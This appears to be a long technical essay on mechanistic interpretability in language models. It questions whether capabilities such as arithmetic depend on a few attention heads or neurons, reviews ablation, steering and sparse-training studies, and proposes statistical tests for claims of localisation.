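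A neuron with a clear meaning may still serve many purposes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote a Gospel. Shone and Dunlap count this as one concept. They found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But ablating the "John" neuron could impair the model's recall of both facts, so the ablation would not be specific to either.

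Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, make a stronger case for neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are understandable building blocks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Most neurons had one main role, and short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

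That result measures how many neurons the model needs for each token separately. The experiment selects the strongest neurons again at every token, so a neuron zeroed at one token may be essential at the next. If each token used a random 7.8% of the neurons, 50 tokens would together use 98%. Real selections overlap more than random ones, but a GSM8K solution has many tokens and could still use a large part of the network. A neuron also isn't important just because it is easy to describe, since an ability might need thousands of neurons that are each easy to describe.

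The figure also depends on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left intact a shared expert that processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

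In a comparison of 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that one model can need a smaller share of its neurons than another but a larger number of them. The table shows how many neurons each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
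| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Larger models still needed a greater number of neurons, so whether they are more concentrated depends on whether we measure share or number. The same ambiguity affects any claim that capabilities are more localised in the heads of larger models.

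### Triggering a task with a few values

Some of the smallest sets of units come from experiments that switch a behaviour on. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 simple tasks, such as translating a word into French or picking the fruit from a list. They gave the model an input with no instructions or examples, so it usually failed. Then they added fixed amounts to a few individual values in the attention heads' outputs at the last token position and checked whether the model now did the task. They call these values neurons, but they are not MLP neurons.

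To choose the values, they compared the model's activations on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. They multiplied each average difference by a gradient to predict its effect on the right answer, and started with the values with the largest predicted effects. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusted which values to change and by how much. The table gives average accuracy on new questions when 64 values were changed. The answer appears in the prompt in "extractive" tasks but not in "abstractive" ones.

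| Model and task type | No intervention | 64 values, one shared strength | 64 values, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 2% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 4% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 1% | 72% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 28% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 3% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 12% | 74% | 96% |

Between 4 and 32 values were often enough. In an earlier abstract, Ernst and colleagues put the smallest share at 0.01%, or about 15 of the 147,456 head outputs in Qwen3 8B.

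The effects of the values were not linear. For translation into French in Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 values with the largest predicted benefits lowered the logit of the right answer. Pairs of values worked best when the two were changed by different amounts, and the two values interacted even though they were in different layers. Refinement improved accuracy in every row of the table, but this does not show how much interactions matter, because refinement also gives each value its own strength and can replace badly chosen values.

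None of this shows that the tasks depend on those few values. A prompt containing only the word "dog" doesn't tell the model to translate it into French. The intervention supplies that instruction, but the French vocabulary is still stored in the rest of the model. Specifying one of 12 tasks takes less than four bits of information, so it is unsurprising that a few numbers can do it. The main experiments add to the chosen values and leave every other component running. A test of dependence would give the model ten worked examples, hold the same values at the levels they have without examples, and check whether the model fails the task.

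More than one small set of values can trigger a task. Intervening on 64 or more values in a single layer was effective, although smaller sets worked better when spread across layers. A set that triggers a task is therefore not necessarily where the model normally represents it. Similarly, the name mover L9H9 can do much of the IOI task alone, but removing it does little damage.

Small sets are also not always specific to one concept. Ernst and colleagues used 256 values at a time to make Gemma 2 9B include a given concept in longer answers. Among the 150 text concepts for which this worked well, 81 values appeared in more than 80% of the sets. So at least a quarter of the average set consisted of values shared by most of the concepts, including unrelated ones.

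In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected MLP neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This is compatible with their result that stopping a model from recalling a fact takes many neurons, because pushing a model towards an answer is easier than blocking every way the model can reach it.

### Models trained to be sparse

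Some training methods can also produce concentration that ordinary training does not. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small OpenAI models on Python code and zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix after every step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, which required choosing between two possible next tokens, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target. They did this by learning which units to keep and mean-ablating the others. The units were small, such as single neurons and single channels within a head.

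At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping only the circuit preserved performance and removing only the circuit severely damaged it, so these circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections. Two MLP neurons signal where the opening mark is and whether it is single or double, and one attention head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two channels that the head uses have a total of 41 connections, only 9 of which belong to the circuit, so these neurons and channels may well have other uses.

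A second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, allowed a stronger test. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When Gao and colleagues gave the complete model long nested lists, it failed to close them properly. The circuit would be unlikely to predict this error if it were merely a product of the pruning.

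These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. In the more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several units that also have other functions.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from existing models instead. An attention edge is a connection that lets a head at one position read from another position. They gave every edge a gate that can close it, then trained the model to use as few edges as possible while keeping its loss near the original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, and its benchmark results stayed close to the original's.

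Draye and colleagues then ranked components by patching them one at a time, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61 of its 144. Across several tasks, including IOI, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads but 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction looks far larger for edges because the training penalised edges, and a head with one open edge still counts as a head.

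Both studies show that a network can do these tasks with a small circuit, and that two networks can perform about equally well even when one is far more concentrated than the other. If anything, the comparisons suggest that ordinary models do not have small circuits, since they needed many more connections or heads. However, the figure of 61 heads may be too high, because ranking heads by their separate effects can put redundant heads in the wrong order.

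In a preliminary attempt to connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quote after a double one. A similar test on another task worked less well. The ordinary model therefore responds to the translated signal, but this is again a test of triggering a behaviour, and it leaves open whether the ordinary model depends on an equally small circuit.

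## What the same heads do outside the test task

A head can be necessary for arithmetic because it does part of the calculation or because it delivers a number that the calculation needs. Removing it produces wrong answers in either case, but Bair and colleagues take a drop in accuracy as a sign that the head did some of the task's computation. If the head only delivers numbers, the calculation happens elsewhere, and the head may also deliver numbers in tasks that involve no arithmetic. The two main maths heads of Llama 3.1 8B, L15H13 and L16H21, seem to deliver numbers.

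### The heads that carry the operands

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the closely related Llama 3 8B on four-token prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one head or MLP at a time with its output on a different calculation. Very few heads had much effect, but most MLPs did. The same three heads mattered for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. At the equals sign, L16H21 attends to the first number, L2H2 to the operator and L15H13 to the second number.

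A head that attends to a number's position may pass on more than that number, because an earlier head could already have combined the two numbers there. Nikankin and colleagues therefore blocked all earlier attention that brought information to the position each head reads from. The circuit worked just as well, so L15H13 passes on information about the second number alone. It cannot work out the difference between the two numbers because it receives only one of them.

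They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. The classifiers worked only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards, which is about where L16H21 delivers the first number.

### Where the calculation happens

Nikankin and colleagues place the calculation in the MLPs of the upper half of the model. They found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for any one operation when the other neurons in those layers were mean-ablated. The calculation is therefore also sparse, using less than 1% of the model's neurons, but it takes about 3,200 of them, and any two operations share only about half.

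Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a rough rule. One neuron fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when the result ends in a particular digit. For "226 − 68 =", many such rules each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 points. Accuracy fell no further because other rules still raised the logit of the right answer.

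With all the MLPs intact, six heads were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20. The blocking experiment covered only the three shared heads, so some of the other multiplication heads may do more than copy.

L13H18, one of those 20, is also on three of the four GSM8K lists from Bair and colleagues' searches. L2H2 is on none of their GSM8K or Arithmetic lists, although all four operations use it. The two studies tested different things, which could explain this. L2H2 may be the only head that can supply the operator when most others are ablated, while in the intact model another head could supply it if L2H2 were missing.

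If L15H13 and L16H21 carry numbers, ablating them removes the MLPs' inputs but leaves the mechanism for subtraction intact. Performance on other tasks that involve numbers should then drop too, which would explain why these heads appear on Quirke's lists for dates and clock times. But the evidence on what the heads carry comes from bare sums. Bair and colleagues noted the match with the earlier work but did not examine what the two heads attend to while the model writes out a solution to a word problem.

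### Heads on ordinary text

Researchers can also run a model on ordinary text and see when a head is active. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for this and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's older models. They conclude that a head's behaviour on ordinary text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". They base this on earlier studies and a few heads they examined themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many heads behave this way.

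One of their cases is a head in an early layer that earlier work had linked to line breaks. It attends from one newline to the previous one and helps the model to track the width of the line. On ordinary text it also does two unrelated things:

- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- The tokenizer also splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

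These three behaviours account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at. The head's queries, keys and outputs also form a separate cluster for each behaviour, which suggests that the head treats them differently. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, so even the rule for years is narrower than it first looked.

Researchers who searched for heads using only questions about historical dates might label this one a date head. HellaSwag or MMLU might not reveal the mistake, because neither is designed to test where a model breaks lines.

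The second case is a head that earlier work had linked to choosing the answer to a multiple-choice question. The examples of ordinary text that activate it most include no multiple-choice questions. To find out what these examples have in common, Luger and colleagues split the head's attention scores into interactions between features, which are directions in activation space with recognisable meanings. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar method.

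The pattern was similar for multiple-choice questions, for labelling the sentiment of a text and for dialogue between two speakers. In each case the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. The features differ between tasks and are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one broad job. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the job precise enough to test.

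If L15H13 fetches numbers for any task that uses them, it would be necessary for arithmetic without being specific to it, just as the answer-selection head may be for multiple-choice tests.

A head can also pass a controlled test almost perfectly and still be poorly understood. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one of the five was foreign. From the country's name, a third head attended more to the foreign city than to any other city 98% of the time. On ordinary text, though, many of the head's examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

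Attention patterns show what a head does but not how much the model relies on it, so ablation is still needed. The patterns are now easy to check for many open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that HeadVis covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. It can be used to check whether a supposed maths head also attends to numbers in dates, prices and sports results.

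### Heads that bind technical terms

The effect of ablating similar heads can differ between models. In *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence*, Tran studied heads that link the words of technical terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text". Ablating them lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. Tran concludes that the smaller model depends on these heads and that the larger one no longer does.

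The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The full study uses 205 prompts, but if each answer is scored right or wrong, no number of answers out of 205 gives 16.7% or 33.3%. An earlier version, Tran's *Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (2026), has the same two figures, and its published prompt file contains 12 prompts, covering three terms. On 12 prompts, the changes are two and four answers. If the ablation used only one of the file's two tasks, they are one and two.

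Results from other models also weaken an explanation based on size. Tran tested five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting point. The heads seemed to support performance in four copies and suppress it in the fifth, so two models of different sizes could give opposite results by chance. In OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablation had almost no effect, but both models scored near the maximum, so the test may have been too easy to show a loss in performance.

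### How the answer format affects specificity

GSM8K requires a written solution while the general benchmarks do not, and long solutions are easier to damage. Suppose a solution has eight steps, the model has a 97% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ruins the answer. The model would solve 78% of problems (0.97⁸), about the same as the intact Llama 3.1 8B. If an ablation lowers the chance for each step to 89%, the score falls to 39%. The same ablation would lower the score on one-step questions by only 8 points.

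The random-head control gives some support to answer length as an explanation, since the GSM8K score fell more than the score on any of the seven other tests, and the Arithmetic score rose slightly. However, the GSM8K average is noisy, and scores on the two code tests, which also require long answers, fell by less than half as much, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

In Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Llama 3.2 1B, the damage to Arithmetic is also evidence against length as the main explanation, because Arithmetic uses fixed answers. But Arithmetic and GSM8K both require the model to retrieve numbers from the prompt, which most questions in the general benchmarks do not. So even the 8B result only separates tasks with numbers from tasks without them, and we can't tell from it whether the heads matter for calculating or for copying.

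A fixed-answer format can also make a model appear to have a capability, as the multiple-choice heads of the smaller Llama models showed. Prompt wording may matter too. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that different formats of the IOI task use distinctly different circuits. A search that uses one format may therefore find heads that matter only for that format.

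### Comparison tasks that would tell these apart

Better comparison tasks would share some of GSM8K's demands and leave out others. The table lists some possible tasks and how ablating the maths heads should affect accuracy on each, depending on what the heads do.

| Task | If the heads copy numbers | If they calculate | If they support long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number: "Ann has ticket 226 and Bob has ticket 68. Bob's ticket is number" | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
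| Recall a word: the same question about the colours of the tickets | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Do one sum: "226 − 68 =" | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Write steps without numbers: list who holds a ball after each of eight passes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| Solve a word problem | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The colour question would show whether the heads copy only numbers or any information the model needs. Researchers could run each task twice, once with fixed options and once with a written answer, so that format doesn't skew the comparison. They should also choose questions that the intact model answers about equally well, because a test that is too easy may hide a loss. Simple recall could survive because other heads can also copy the number, so its survival alone would not prove that the maths heads calculate.

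There is some evidence that parts of a task can be separated in this way. Nam's *Causal Head Gating* used contrasts between tasks to isolate the heads behind particular components of a task, and found that following instructions and learning from examples in the prompt rely on separable mechanisms in Llama 3 models. It also found that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, so the predictions in the table may not hold exactly.

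Researchers could also separate the three demands within a single word problem by giving the ablated model a correct solution and measuring how well it predicts each token. In "6 boxes of 14 pens make 6 × 14 = 84 pens", the second 6 and the second 14 are copied from earlier in the text, 84 is calculated, and the last word is not a number. If the ablated heads copy numbers, the model should have trouble predicting the repeated 6 and 14 as well as 84. If they calculate, it should have trouble only with 84.

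A later step that reuses 84 would test whether the model can copy a value it has calculated. Even intact models can fail at this. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) shows models that cannot report a value they worked out moments earlier. Many of these errors arose when the model had to retrieve the value, although the correct value was in its context.

Patching offers a more direct test of L15H13. Researchers could save its output at the equals sign of "300 − 51 =" and insert it at the equals sign of "226 − 68 =". The model's answer should move towards 175 (226 − 51) if the head carries the second number, or towards 249 (300 − 51) if it carries the result of a calculation. Nikankin and colleagues ran similar swaps, but they scored only the answers to the two original problems, so they could not detect a mixed answer such as 175.

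## Tests a claim of sparse localisation should pass

Ablating a group of components can hurt performance far more than ablating random ones, even on new questions, when the group carries no information about the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found such a group of 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. The model had to pick a country's capital from two options. Zeroing the neurons cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the group reduced the lead nearly as much on ten new questions, and the neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly. But when Yavuz gave the neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead did not change. The neurons had nearly the same values whichever country the question was about, so zeroing them only removed a constant that the answer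 relied on.

A claim of localisation therefore needs several tests that catch different mistakes. The table lists eight proposed tests, roughly ordered by the compute they need, for the claim that arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the five heads from the stratified search (L15H13, L16H2, L12H12, L16H21 and L13H18). One unit of compute is one run of the model on 100 questions, and later tests reuse results from earlier ones.

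| Test | What it rules out | Pass criterion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Any five heads from these layers would do as much damage | More damage than each of 19 random groups | 19 |
| Fresh data | The heads matter only for the questions used to find them | Similar damage on new questions and wordings | 24 |
| Other ablation types | The model misses a constant, not information | Clear damage from mean ablation and resampling too | 24 |
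| Specificity | The heads serve a format, or every task | Little damage to other tasks in the same format | 25, plus writing the tasks |
| Stability | The list is an accident of one search | The same heads in at least 80% of repeated searches | 200 |
| Sufficiency | The capability needs most of the other heads too | Most of the accuracy survives with few heads kept | 1,000 |
| Search for backups | Other heads can take over | No other head matters much more once the five are gone | 1,000 |
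| Prediction of new masks | Interactions matter across the model | Interaction terms barely improve held-out R² | 5,000 |

### The four cheaper tests

Random groups are a fair comparison only if they resemble the heads under test. To match the layers of the five maths heads, each random group should have one head from each of layers 12, 13 and 15 and two from layer 16. The random heads' outputs should also be about as large as the maths heads' outputs, since zeroing a larger output disturbs the residual stream more. If the maths heads were no different from such groups, zeroing them would do more damage than zeroing any of the 19 random groups only one time in 20. Unmatched controls can make ordinary heads look special. Quirke could identify the kind of task in a prompt from the outputs of his selected heads, but random heads from the same layers did at least as well.

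The comparison has to use new questions, because the search chose these heads for the damage they did on its own 100 questions. It should also include new wordings. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes separate searches on different versions of the same task, such as IOI sentences with three people. Across 136 pairs of versions, a circuit found on one version often failed on the other. For some pairs of IOI versions, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other version.

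Different sets of components can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, searches on different inputs found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. Researchers should therefore compare what two groups of heads do on the same questions, not just count the heads they share.

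Mean ablation or resampling would expose a group like Yavuz's neurons. The maths heads have passed the mean-ablation half of this test, which did nearly as much damage as zero ablation. For resampling, the replacement values should come from a word problem that differs only in its numbers. This should do a lot of damage if the heads carry numbers, but little if they help with the format or with writing long answers.

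A test of specificity needs comparison tasks in the same format as GSM8K, because ablating heads that only handle that format would also leave scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks intact. It also helps to ablate heads that a search found for another task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) did this for six tasks in five models, using circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Some of this overlap may be due to the MLP blocks, which many tasks probably need, so a list of five heads might be more specific. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within a task.

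### The closure test

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) turned the comparison with random groups into a pass-or-fail test called closure. Xu chose the groups of heads without measuring any damage. He or she recorded how strongly each head focused on a single position in each of 2,000 texts, then grouped heads that tended to be focused in the same texts. The closure test zeroes one of these groups and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

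For a group to pass, the loss must rise and both the accuracy and the correct token's logit must fall. At least one of these changes must also be well outside the range for the random groups, and at most one random group may raise the loss as much. The table shows the results for the loss.

| Model and text | Heads in the group | Change in loss without the group | Average change without a random group |
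|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated patterns | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated patterns | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

All four groups of heads in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B pass, although Xu calls the 25-head group a weak pass. The group in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, fails because the model predicts the text better without those heads.

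The statistical evidence for the OLMoE group was good. Xu sorted the texts into four sets according to which experts processed them. In one set, the groups of heads matched the heads' known types with a score of 0.191, compared with 0 for chance and at most 0.151 for ten random ways of sorting the texts. Yet zeroing the OLMoE group lowered the loss by 0.65 on Xu's set and by 1.25 on the other texts. The heads tend to focus on the same texts, but on balance their output makes the predictions worse.

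Xu also ran the test on versions of the models saved earlier in training. In an early version of Pythia 1B, some heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no harm. In an early version of OLMo 1B, removing the heads that would later attend to the start of the text lowered accuracy, although they hardly attended to it yet. A head's attention pattern is therefore not evidence that the model relies on that head.

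The passes are less secure than the failure. Five controls are too few, because a group no different from random would still have a one in six chance of doing the most damage. Xu's general protocol also draws control heads from anywhere in the model, whereas the OLMo group for natural text lies entirely in the first two layers, where some heads matter to many tasks. That group raised the loss by 36 standard deviations more than its controls did. For the repeated patterns, where the controls came from the same layer, the difference for OLMo was only 1.8 standard deviations. The intact OLMo model also completed only 1% of the repeated patterns correctly, so it could hardly do that task.

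Xu recommends the logit of the right token as the main measure, but it can fall without changing the model's predictions. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary, minus the right token's logit. In Pythia 1B on natural text, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the fall was therefore part of a general fall in the logits, which softmax ignores. Measuring the difference between two logits would have cancelled out this general fall. Xu interprets the gap between the logit and the loss as a sign that later layers partly rebuild what the group contributed. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group matters.

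### How much the result depends on the search

Researchers have long tested circuits in ways that are hard to compare. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate units or the connections between them
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a damaged one
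- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the published circuit studies it compares had made the same six choices.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate with a margin of error. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the entire search on each. They also varied the wording, the replacement values and the search settings. In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, nearly every kind of variation produced very different circuits. Approximate search methods cause only some of this instability. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of patching a single connection varied widely from one IOI prompt to another.

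Méloux and colleagues compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index also works for lists of heads. It averages 0.37 across the six pairs of GSM8K lists from Bair and colleagues' four searches, and 0.13 for code. Two random lists of five heads would almost always score 0, so the lists overlap far more than chance would explain, but most of the heads on each code list appear on no other.

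If researchers saved whether each answer was right under each mask, they could bootstrap the questions without running the model again. They would resample the questions, recalculate the 100 accuracies and refit the Lasso many times, then keep only the heads that reach the top five in at least 80% of the fits. Testing how much the list depends on which heads happened to share a mask would require new masks and therefore new runs.

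Even a perfect search might not find a unique circuit, because several circuits can produce the same behaviour. In earlier work on small networks trained on toy tasks, Méloux and colleagues found multiple circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in language models. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same final output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences in output do not change which answer the model gives.

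Yavuz found such alternatives within small groups of neurons. Each question took two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Setting 12 neurons to the values they have when the model answers only the first step often made the model prefer that step's answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, for 10 or 11 questions in each of three models. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the intact model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was surer (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

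Arithmetic could have many sufficient circuits and still depend on a few heads. If keeping extra heads never impairs a capability, removing a set of heads destroys that capability exactly when every sufficient circuit includes at least one head from the set. For example, a thousand different circuits could all include L15H13. That head would then be necessary, even though none of the circuits would be the only mechanism.

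### Sufficiency, backups and new masks

The maths heads already fail a strict test of sufficiency, so a graded test would be more informative. Researchers could start with all heads ablated, restore them in order of importance, and record how many the model needs to regain half its intact accuracy. They could then repeat this with the five maths heads kept ablated. If the model never regained half its accuracy, no other heads could replace those five. The result will depend on the ablation method, as it does for the IOI circuit.

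Researchers can search for backup heads by conditional co-ablation, removing the five heads and looking for others whose effect grows. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they found this way to an incomplete IOI circuit, their measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Held-out R² on new masks takes the most compute of the eight tests, but it is the only one that covers interactions throughout the model. The masks have to remove enough heads at once to include both members of important pairs.

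### A proposed test of additivity for the five maths heads

Researchers could test directly whether the effects of the five maths heads add up by ablating every combination of them, though this is a proposal, not a published result. Five heads have 32 subsets, including the empty one, which leaves the model intact. Running all 1,319 GSM8K test questions on each subset would require 42,208 answers, about four times as many as the original search with 100 masks. Researchers could then use the accuracies to calculate every interaction among the heads, from the ten between pairs to the one involving all five.

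An accuracy of 65% on 1,319 questions has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,319), or 1.3 points. A pairwise interaction combines four accuracies: with both heads, without A, without B and without either. If their errors were independent, the interaction's standard error would be √4 = 2 times as large, or 2.6 points. On 100 questions, a single accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The table shows how the error grows with the number of heads in the interaction.

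| Heads involved | Number of terms | Accuracies in each term | Standard error, 1,319 questions | Standard error, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 7.4 | 27.0 |

With ten pairs to test, an interaction should count as real only if it differs from zero by more than about 2.8 standard errors, or 7 points on the full test set. The earlier estimate for L15H13 and L16H21 was about −21 points, which is eight standard errors on that set, so the experiment would easily confirm or refute it. On 100 questions, the same estimate is only about two standard errors, too few to tell it from noise.

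The real errors should be smaller, because the model answers the same questions each time. Researchers can calculate the interaction for each question, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

(without A) + (without B) − (with both) − (without either)

If the result is +1 or −1 for 20% of the questions and 0 for the rest, the standard error of the average is at most √(0.2/1,319), or about 1.2 percentage points.

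Many small interactions can add up even if none stands out. In Yavuz's two-step questions, only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above the noise threshold, but the combined effect of a subset of neurons was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers should therefore also compare the loss from removing all five heads at once with the sum of the five separate losses. The unpaired standard error of that comparison is about 6 points, because the comparison counts the intact model's accuracy four times.

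Right-or-wrong scoring can itself create interactions. To check for this, researchers could repeat the 32 runs and measure how well the model predicts fixed, correct solutions. An interaction that appears only in the accuracies probably comes from the scoring.

Random masks would be a very inefficient way to collect the same data. If each head had a 2% chance of being ablated, ablating a given pair together 20 times would take about 50,000 evaluations. Each of those 20 masks would also remove about 20 other heads.

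Quirke has already ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of his five-head lists in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This took 45 to 90 minutes for each model and task on one A100 GPU. He reported the separate and joint losses but not the interactions. The same test on GSM8K would take much longer, because his prompts were short and he scored a given answer rather than having the model generate one.

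Testing the 32 subsets of the five heads cannot measure how those heads interact with the other 1,019. The search for backups measures some of these interactions. On 100 questions, the change in a head's effect has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the largest of 1,019 changes could reach 30 points by chance. A better search would screen the heads by how well the model predicts fixed solutions, then retest the 20 strongest candidates on the full test set. It would still miss two heads outside the five that are redundant with each other.

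### Localisation and editing

Bair and colleagues suggest that their method could help with targeted model editing. However, as they note, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that editing the weights a localisation method identifies is not always the most effective way to change a model's behaviour.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit at a location confirms that the behaviour is encoded there. They adapted alignment methods to find the best possible edit at any chosen location in a language model. In one example, the evidence from edits seemed to favour a particular location, but the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

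Ablation is less vulnerable to this objection. Many parts of a model may be able to supply a signal that changes its answers, but zeroing a head removes only what that head was contributing. In Bair and colleagues' control, removing five random heads did little damage, so the choice of heads mattered. Even so, anyone who wants to edit the maths heads should compare the result with equally well-chosen edits elsewhere in the model.

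### Which uses need which tests

How many of these tests a claim needs depends on its purpose.

| Test | Choosing heads to study | Explaining a mechanism | Removing a capability | Making a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other ablation types | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Specificity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
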